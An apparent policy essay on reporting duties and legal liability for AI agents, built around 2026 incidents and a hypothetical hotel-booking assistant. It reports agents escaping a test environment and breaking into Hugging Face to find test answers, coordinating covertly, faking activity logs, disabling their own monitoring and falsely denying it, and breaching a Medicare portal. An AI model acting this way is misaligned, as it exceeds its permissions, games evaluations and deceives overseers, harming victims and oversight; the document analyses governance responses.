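In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an internal research model that it never planned to release. Agents running on these models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They had also found ways to coordinate with one another.

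| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw forbidden internet access. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or its significance. |
| 11 July | Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Neither company had noticed. |
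| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion by AI agents that week and had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were. |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected their activity to the Hugging Face breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public. |
| 28 July | OpenAI said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. |
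| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report, which included the signs from late May. |

OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly, about a day after making the connection. But that was ten days after the agents started running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team saw the first signs. The main failure was in passing a warning between teams. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company improved the monitoring after studying this case.

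Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI decided how much to tell and when. Its 21 July announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the signs from May (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later, with executives at other AI companies demanding details, the company promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune reported.

METR wrote its August review of the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The account of who knew what in May therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

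### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's list

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government is planning tougher rules.

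The effects may have been minor, but a government that doesn't know about a breach cannot check that for itself, warn patients or look for other damage. The delay of more than two months was much longer than in the Hugging Face case, where the victim detected the intrusion within days. A victim that doesn't detect a breach has to rely on the company whose agent was responsible to report it.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later, it described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

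Other developers can use the list to look for the same behaviour in their own agents. It cannot show how common such incidents are, because OpenAI chose what to include and only knows about those it detected. Johnson reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Mission Local also mentions a May incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website, which Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed. A company that publishes 19 cases may be looking harder than one that publishes two, so a customer should not choose between them based on those numbers.

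### Which rules would have caught these cases

Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. This works when an outside intruder is responsible, because the intruder won't report it. In a control incident, however, the company that runs the agent is often in the best position to know what happened. NIST, NSA and CISA make a related distinction between control incidents, where an AI system is the source, and cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. Rules for agents need to require the company that runs the agent to report control incidents.

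The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported for some AI systems. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must normally report within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a disruption of infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice for those developers, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

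The Hugging Face breach plausibly falls under the EU code. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a research model that a developer never puts on the market, but the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of leading models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the Hugging Face breach arguably did not qualify. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows that catastrophic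 risk has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena thought that the test of hacking skills was probably not designed to provoke deception. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and doubted that a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries could show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. On 10 August an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold". About two weeks later, the METR and Redwood report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is further evidence of deception, but it does not settle whether the increase in catastrophic risk was large enough.

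Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Such a system could give companies a safe way to report problems, but it would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about Medicare in June.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contains the only proposal here aimed at ordinary consumers. Developers and deployers of consumer agents would have to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about unauthorised actions, financial damage and major harmful departures from a user's instructions. The deadline would depend on severity. One example is an agent that books a costly partner hotel.

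| Rule or proposal | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach | $900 booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Covered | Covered if nobody instructed the agent to do it | Perhaps, if $300 over the limit is "significant" and no attacker caused it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Plausibly covered | Unlikely, since the victim was outside the EU | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered, according to California | Probably not covered, given the minor effects | Not covered |
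| Secure AI Development Act (bill) | Only if OpenAI chose to report | Only if OpenAI chose to report | Only if the company chose to report and the system accepted such cases |
| Stanford HAI proposal | Not covered, because these were not consumer agents | Only if it was a consumer agent | Covered |

No single rule in the table would have required a report in all three cases. A legislature could require developers to report incidents, including those involving models they use only internally, and place a separate reporting duty on companies that offer agents to consumers.

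Even the Stanford proposal would probably miss many of the commission bookings, and finding those will still take an audit. A deployer has little reason to hide an accidental $900 charge that the user will see anyway, but to report a biased $590 booking, it would have to admit that it had put its own profit ahead of its user.

### How serious an incident should be

A high reporting threshold limits the number of reports but delays learning until someone has been hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws set the threshold too high for a report that requires little more than a date and a summary. They propose that companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or show a failure of safety measures, even if nobody was harmed.

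If the reporting threshold is too low, trivial reports would overwhelm regulators. If consumer agents made a million hotel bookings a month and 1% went over the user's limit, the FTC would receive 10,000 reports a month from hotel bookings alone. A threshold of, say, $5,000 in losses per booking would solve that problem but exclude nearly every hotel booking.

Counting the total loss from each fault would be better. One $900 booking puts a user $300 over the limit. If the same software error does this to 2,000 users, the total loss is $600,000, and the deployer should report it to the FTC promptly. The deployer could report isolated mistakes as quarterly totals.

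Near-misses need a lower reporting threshold than incidents, but the reports should mostly stay inside the company. What OpenAI's team saw in May was arguably a control incident, although no one outside the company had yet been harmed. If staff had been required to log every such event in a register that the security team reviewed each week, someone might have connected the May observation with the July outage. Auditors could sample the register, and a regulator could receive a periodic summary. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near-misses, but they list developing such scores as future work.

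### When the clock starts

California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York allows 72 hours. Neither deadline would have made much difference in the Hugging Face case if it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. If the deadline ran from the observation in late May, even California's would have passed by mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

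When a reporting deadline starts to run matters more than how many days it allows. If the clock starts only when senior managers conclude that an incident has occurred, a company gains time by not investigating. If it starts when any employee has a suspicion, the company will report many false alarms or discourage staff from writing suspicions down. A reasonable compromise is to start it when an employee whose job includes safety or security has good reason to think an incident has occurred, and to require other staff to pass concerns to that employee.

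Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying reporting to the public policy purposes it serves. This suggests setting different deadlines for different recipients. Victims need to know within hours, while they can still change passwords or cancel a room. An authority that may have to intervene needs a short notice within a few days, but researchers trying to prevent the next incident can wait months for a thorough report.

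Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. The EU code of practice is similar, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

Early reports will contain mistakes, and the law should allow companies to correct them without penalty. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected parts of it on 30 July, including a passage about which outside parties were involved (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that incidents with their agents had gone further than the companies had first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

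### Who may read a report and who may make one

Companies' reports to California are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Even if the Hugging Face breach had met the threshold, a report to the state would not by itself have informed the public or the owners of the four other accounts.

Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and companies will write more frankly if rivals and plaintiffs can't read every word. But Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, who had only the public facts. They also criticise state laws that limit what agencies may share, since the federal government will usually lead on threats to national security.

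Most of what the public needs to know about an incident would not help an attacker. A company can publish the dates, the harm, how it noticed the incident and when it told the victims, and withhold any method an attacker could copy until the flaw is fixed.

Employees may know about an incident long before a regulator does. California's law bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but it covers only those whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the events in this section also fall well short of a catastrophe. An engineer who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach in July might have had no clear protection. A broader law could protect anyone who reports a control incident in good faith to a regulator or the victim.

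Such protection would not have solved the problem in May. OpenAI's account suggests that the information did not reach the people who needed it, and gives no sign that the team was afraid to speak. Staff also need someone to report to.

Governance frameworks must also specify whether the developer or the deployer reports an incident. The hotel assistant's deployer receives the user's complaint, but only the developer may be able to see that the same model is overspending for customers of ten different deployers. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as unfinished work. Until someone settles that division, contracts should require each company to tell the other promptly about incidents, and the law could let one report count for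 both.

### What victims need

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does advise organisations to accept reports from third parties and to coordinate with those affected. But it is voluntary and written for the companies that run the agents, so victims cannot use it to demand anything.

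The victim of an attack may lack the means to investigate it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead used an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company advises others to have such a model ready, but a small hotel or a local clinic is unlikely to have the computers or the staff to do so.

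The company responsible for the agent could do much of this work for the victim. A reporting law could require the company to tell victims which systems and data the agent reached, hand over the relevant log entries, list any passwords or keys that need replacing, and name a person to contact. These duties should apply before anyone decides who compensates the victim, because a patient whose records an agent copied needs to know even while liability is in dispute.

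Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to write incident notification into their contracts with suppliers of agents. That would help the hotel assistant's deployer, which has a contract with the model's developer. A stranger whose systems the agent enters by mistake has no such contract, so only a legal duty can guarantee that the stranger hears about the incident.

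## Deciding who pays for harm

Suppose the hotel assistant mistakes a nightly rate for the full price and pays $900 for a nonrefundable three-night stay. Reporting the error does not return the money. The stay cost $300 more than the user's limit, and the user could try to recover that amount from the hotel, the deployer that offers the assistant, or the developer of the model. If every claim fails, the user bears the loss.

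Existing law offers four ways to decide who pays. Under contract and agency law, the outcome depends on whether the assistant had authority to make the booking, and under negligence law, it depends on whether someone took too little care. Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another committed. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, sometimes under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

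### Authority to make the booking

When someone (the principal) appoints a human agent, the principal must sometimes honour a contract that the agent had no permission to make. This happens when the principal's own conduct gave the other party good reason to think the agent had permission, which lawyers call apparent authority. The principal then pays the other party and can recover from the agent any amount above what the principal had authorised.

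American law treats the user of a software agent in much the same way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's analysis, considers a case in which a user tells a tool to buy running shoes for under $100 and the tool pays £250. The analysis concludes that UETA seems to leave the user responsible by default.

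However, an assistant has no money, so the user has to seek the excess from its provider. The terms of service usually make this difficult. According to Proskauer, the terms for early agent devices generally disclaim responsibility for what the products do and require users to cover claims that arise from their use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms because the company hid them or they are grossly unfair, but a user would have to go to court to find out whether a particular set of terms is enforceable.

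Banks are taking a similar position. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October 2026 that they will bear any losses if they give an agent their login details. American rules on electronic transfers cap a customer's losses from unauthorised payments, but they generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer handed over the means of access. A limited credential puts the user in a stronger position, because if the hotel can see that the assistant may spend only $600, it has no good reason to believe the limit is $900.

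Section 10(2) of UETA also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent cancel the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this right by contract. For example, a guest who typed "30 nights" instead of "3" into a hotel's booking program could use this right if the program charged the card without showing a confirmation page.

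The section is a poor fit for the $900 booking because the user's own assistant made the error. The official UETA comment on section 9 treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own, so the user could argue that the assistant's error was legally the user's. But the hotel could cite the comment on section 10, which limits the right to human errors and leaves a program's errors to the ordinary law of mistake. The hotel could also point out that its website displayed the $900 total before payment. Nobody has settled whether a page that only a program processed gives a person an opportunity to correct an error.

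A legislature could extend this right to errors by a consumer's own agent, but the hotel would then lose a sale because of a fault in software it did not choose and could not inspect. If the agent's provider could have prevented the error, it makes more sense for the provider to pay.

### Carelessness by the provider

To win in negligence, the user must show that the provider owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss as a result. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes a common way to judge reasonable care, the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

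cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

A program that compares the total on the payment page with the user's limit costs a few cents to run, so a deployer would have trouble justifying leaving it out. The user could also cite guidance from Singapore's IMDA, which has told organisations not to rely on instructions alone. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). In *Agentic AI Part II*, the firm suggests that negligence may become the dominant claim because it is so flexible.

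Proving the cause is harder because the deployer holds the log and even a good check misses some errors, so the user may be unable to show that it would have caught this one. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. They multiply the total harm by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. If a proper check stops 90% of such errors, the user would receive 0.9 × $300 = $270.

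Many American courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, especially when the parties have a contract that could have addressed the loss. This rule could defeat the hotel user's claim even if the deployer was clearly careless.

Careless statements are a partial exception, and the best-known case about an automated system and a customer involved one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow applications after travel, according to another page of its website. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and could not get a refund.

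In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

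*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and it concerned a statement rather than an action. The decision would help the hotel user if the assistant had said "the total is $300" and the user had relied on that in approving the booking. If the assistant paid without telling the user anything, the user had no statement to rely on and would have to claim ordinary negligence, which is a weaker ground.

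### Answering for another's wrong

An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. A court asks whether the employer controlled the worker and whether the wrong fell within the job. If a travel agency's clerk had carelessly booked the $900 room, the agency would have to pay. Booking hotels is as clearly the assistant's job as it is the clerk's.

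Vicarious liability passes a wrong from one legal person to another, and an AI assistant isn't a legal person. It cannot owe a duty of care, so it cannot breach one, and the deployer cannot be vicariously liable. A legislature could close this gap without giving AI systems legal personhood by making the deployer liable for conduct that would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. Herbosch thinks today's law needs only adjustments, but accepts that liability may have to depend more on the agent's own behaviour as agents become more capable.

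Such a rule would need to specify who counts as the employer. The user gives the assistant its orders, but a consumer who asks it to book a hotel has no control over how it searches or pays. The consumer should not owe money to six hotels because the assistant reserved rooms at all of them. The deployer is the better choice for consumer assistants, while a company that configures an agent for its own staff looks more like an employer itself.

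Courts can also apply agency law to the companies involved. In a case against Workday, a personnel software vendor, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the company's AI screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. PYMNTS notes that this could make the vendor directly liable, not only the employers.

### The assistant as a defective product

American product liability distinguishes manufacturing flaws from design flaws. If a factory fits a faulty brake to one car, the maker is strictly liable. If every car has the same weak brake, the injured driver usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn.

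Herbosch explains that harmful AI outputs mostly come from training, so courts tend to treat them as design defects and strict liability rarely applies. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. The comparison is a little strained, since bad data affects every copy of a model, but the approach would spare victims from having to propose a better way to train one. It wouldn't help with the $900 booking, because product liability traditionally covers injury and property damage, not overspending.

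The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products is more generous to victims but has similar limits. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and AI providers as manufacturers. Victims do not have to prove fault, and contracts cannot exclude or limit their claims. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

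The directive also eases the victim's burden of proof. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, and it is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

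However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough for a claim on their own, so the user would recover nothing for the $900 booking. If the assistant deleted the user's family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of restoring them, even if a malicious web page had triggered the deletion, because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect. But if the assistant deleted email from an account the user also used for work, the claim would probably fail, because the directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately.

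### A break-in at a stranger's hotel

Now suppose the assistant finds no room within the budget. It discovers a flaw in a small hotel's website, enters the reservation system, copies guest records and cancels someone else's booking to free a room. Nobody told it to do this. The hotel spends $20,000 on repairs and has never dealt with the user or the provider.

| Route | What the hotel must show | Main obstacle |
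|---|---|---|
| Contract and agency | A contract, or the user's authority for the break-in | There is no contract, and the user only asked for a room |
| Negligence | The provider took too little care against a foreseeable break-in | The provider may deny owing strangers this duty, and it holds most of the evidence |
| Vicarious liability | Someone for whom the provider answers committed a wrong | The law does not recognise the assistant as a wrongdoer |
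| Product liability | A defect caused a kind of harm that the law covers | American courts may see only financial loss, and the EU directive compensates only individuals |

Negligence is the most promising basis for liability. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an article for insurers, Douglas writes that AI strains the law on two points, foreseeability and causation. The breaches of 2026 have made foreseeability easier for victims to prove, because a developer can no longer plausibly claim that nobody expected an agent to break into a system it was not told to attack. A court would still have to decide what precautions were reasonable.

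Criminal law is less useful because the main American hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to establish when no person wanted the break-in. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do things a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Guests in the EU may have a separate claim under data protection law for their copied records, and the product liability directive leaves that claim intact.

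No case has yet clarified any of this. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. That decision may have suited both companies, but it left everyone else without a ruling, and a small hotel would have to pay for the first test case itself.

### The state of the law in December 2026

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the product liability directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies first put on the market after 8 December. One private party cannot sue another under a directive until a country has adopted it. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*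 (2026). Victims there may have to rely on the older rules for some time. Disputes are also likely over AI assistants that companies launched before the deadline and have kept updating since.

The EU had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a victim had shown harm and fault, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. After the breaches of 2026, several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, spoke publicly about the gaps. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), a podcast interview from October, Benifei discusses the case for a renewed European approach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough. The act sets rules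 for companies and lets regulators fine them, but the fines don't compensate victims.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents show who must pay and that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Relying on liability instead of regulation works only if someone is legally liable, and perhaps no one is liable for the break-in described above.

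Two proposals in Congress would make AI developers liable for more harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to reasonably limit their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan published a draft in October that would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Neither proposal would cover the $900 booking if Congress limited it to serious harms. Neither had become law when Stanciuc described them.

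Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, took a different view of who is responsible at a Reuters event on 25 September. He said that agents are tools, and that audit trails from supposed cases of uncontrolled AI showed the systems following instructions that someone had given them. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, stresses that these were conference remarks, not a rule. Ferguson's view is a sound reason not to blame the software, but it is less helpful for deciding which person should pay, because the hotel user did give an instruction and had no way of knowing that it might lead to a break-in.

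Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's argument, but a claimant still has to prove carelessness and causation. Srinivasan (2026) points out that the law has no rule for dividing responsibility when agents from several developers combine without a person's direct authorisation. Srinivasan offers three options: each developer could be liable for the whole loss, each could pay in proportion to its fault, or courts could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

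### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom they call the least-cost avoider. That party then has a financial reason to take precautions that are worth taking. Suppose that one hotel booking in 100 goes wrong and each error costs $300, so that the average loss is $3 a booking. The provider could run an automatic check for $0.05 that stops 90% of the errors, which would save

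0.01 × 0.90 × $300 = $2.70 per booking

The user could also check, at the cost in time and the catch rates used earlier for an attentive and a tired reviewer.

| Who checks | Cost per booking | Errors stopped | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's software | $0.05 | 90% | $2.70 | $2.65 |
| Attentive user | $0.17 | 70% | $2.10 | $1.93 |
| Tired user | $0.17 | 5% | $0.15 | −$0.02 |

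If users bear every loss, the provider gains nothing from the software check except perhaps a better reputation, so it may not run it. If the provider bears every loss, it can spend $0.05 on the check to avoid $2.70 in expected losses. The check leaves $0.30 of expected loss, and an attentive user could save at most $0.21 of that by spending $0.17 worth of time, assuming the errors that get past the software are no harder for a person to spot. Rules that make users review everything therefore require the more expensive precaution first.

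On the provider's side, either the developer or the deployer may be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the model itself tends to confuse nightly rates with totals, and retraining it would cost $200,000 and save $1.50 a booking. A deployer with 50,000 bookings a year would save only $75,000 annually. The developer supplies ten such deployers, so retraining would prevent $750,000 of losses a year. Liability for faults that appear across many products should therefore end up with the developer.

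When the fault lies in permissions, instructions or missing limits, the deployer can prevent the harm at lower cost than the developer. Hennis describes a sales team that gives an agent permission to change customer records and asks it to merge duplicates. The agent merges the records of two different customers, and one customer's history disappears. The developer is responsible for a faulty method of matching records, but the team chose to let the agent make changes without a review. In the hotel case, the deployer chose to leave the $600 limit in the instructions, although the payment system could have enforced it.

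Sometimes the user can easily prevent the harm, such as when only they know that a meeting is in Portland, Maine, and not Portland, Oregon. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate, and argues that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. By that standard, a company's purchasing department should bear more responsibility than a tourist. JPMorgan's position is fair to a customer who ignored an easy way to grant limited access, but not to one whose bank offered only a password.

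Britain has applied the same reasoning to cars. According to a policy brief by interface, a European think tank, the Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. Someone who isn't driving can't easily prevent a crash. The comparison works for an assistant that books a hotel without being asked, but less well for one whose user chose the hotel from a clear list.

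A court may not know which party could have prevented an error, and the companies will blame each other. Consumers should not have to wait for the companies to settle that dispute. The law could make the deployer pay the consumer, then let it recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. The EU directive works similarly for the harms it covers: each liable company can owe the victim the full amount and may then claim a contribution from the others.

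### Strict liability, reversed proof and insurance

Weil favours strict liability for the developers of the most advanced AI. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares them to people who use dynamite or keep a tiger and must compensate an injured neighbour however careful they were. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous because they create large risks even when people take care. Strict liability also encourages developers to look for precautions that no court has yet thought of, whereas a negligence rule lets them stop once they have done what courts expect.

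The dynamite comparison works well when an assistant breaks into a hotel's reservation system. The hotel did not choose the risk, does not benefit from it, and could have done little to prevent it besides fixing its website. The comparison works poorly for ordinary bookings, which are neither rare nor very dangerous. Making the developer pay for all losses from these bookings would also remove the user's reason to name the right city. A legislature could impose strict liability for break-ins and physical harm to strangers, and reduce compensation for users who contributed to their own loss.

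Herbosch is concerned that heavy liability could discourage products that are worth having. Early versions of a technology may benefit society mainly by leading to better versions later, and developers cannot charge today's customers for that later benefit. Herbosch therefore sees a case for society to bear part of the risk. This argument is stronger for medical tools and self-driving cars than for shopping assistants, whose current customers can decide whether the service is worth a price that includes the cost of errors.

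A milder proposal keeps liability based on fault but reverses the burden of proof, so the provider has to show it took reasonable care. This suits harm caused by agents because the provider holds the log, the test results and the model. It also encourages good record-keeping, since a deployer that can prove its $0.05 check ran on the booking would have a defence. The withdrawn EU proposal was more modest, because victims still had to show fault before a court would presume causation.

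Courts already apply a weak form of reversed proof. Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been but produced no evidence, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. The disadvantage of reversed proof is that a careful provider pays nothing. Even with the check, one booking in 1,000 goes wrong, and that user bears the full $300. Strict liability would let the provider spread that cost over all its customers at $0.30 a booking.

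Compulsory insurance compensates victims when the defendant cannot pay, which is why most countries require it for cars. A deployer with a million bookings a year could expect $300,000 in remaining losses, a predictable sum that an insurer could cover. The insurer would also have a reason to ask whether the payment system enforces limits and whether anyone audits the log. But if it charged every deployer the same premium, careful deployers would subsidize careless ones, and they would all lose the incentive to run the check.

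Insurance does not determine who is liable, so it has to be combined with one of the other rules. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for further study of how to combine approaches to liability for autonomous AI. For consumer assistants, a sensible combination is to require the deployer to pay unless it proves that it took care, and to back that duty with insurance. Strict liability is easier to justify when an agent harms a stranger.

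### Large harms, small firms and slow courts

Liability is a weak deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 million does something that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can't pay more than $500 million, so its expected cost is only $50,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, and insurers are unlikely to cover the full amount.

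In a commentary for LawAI, Weil acknowledges that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. In the example above, if a lesser incident revealed the danger about once in ten years, an extra $100 million in each such case would raise the company's expected cost to the full $10 million. The company could afford these damages. But someone would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and courts usually reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct. Safety rules that apply before harm occurs are still necessary for risks of this size.

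Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it cannot update the copies or cut off a user who removes the safeguards. The developer is best placed to prevent harm only before release, when it can still test the model and decide whether to publish it. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects. A person who substantially modifies a product and then markets it is treated as its manufacturer. These rules can leave a stranger uncompensated when the person who harmed them ran a modified model privately and has no money.

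Small firms fear the cost of claims. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, and has favoured a federal moratorium. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil replies that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Liability has an advantage for small firms over licences and compulsory audits because its expected cost grows with use. In the hotel example, a deployer that checks 1,000 bookings a year would expect to pay about $300 in compensation, while an audit might cost more than the firm's entire revenue.

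That average does not help a firm that loses one large case. Januschewsky, who builds software alone with an AI programming agent, considers the new product liability rules more important for such businesses than the AI Act. The EU directive lets a larger manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small company that supplies its software components. The victim can still claim from both companies. Affordable group insurance would protect small firms without leaving their customers uncompensated.

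The remaining objection is that courts are slow and a lost $300 is rarely worth a lawsuit. Moffatt waited just over 15 months from the first flight to the decision, even in a tribunal meant to handle small claims cheaply. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) still describes lawsuits as one of the main near-term ways to get redress, because federal legislation is moving slowly.

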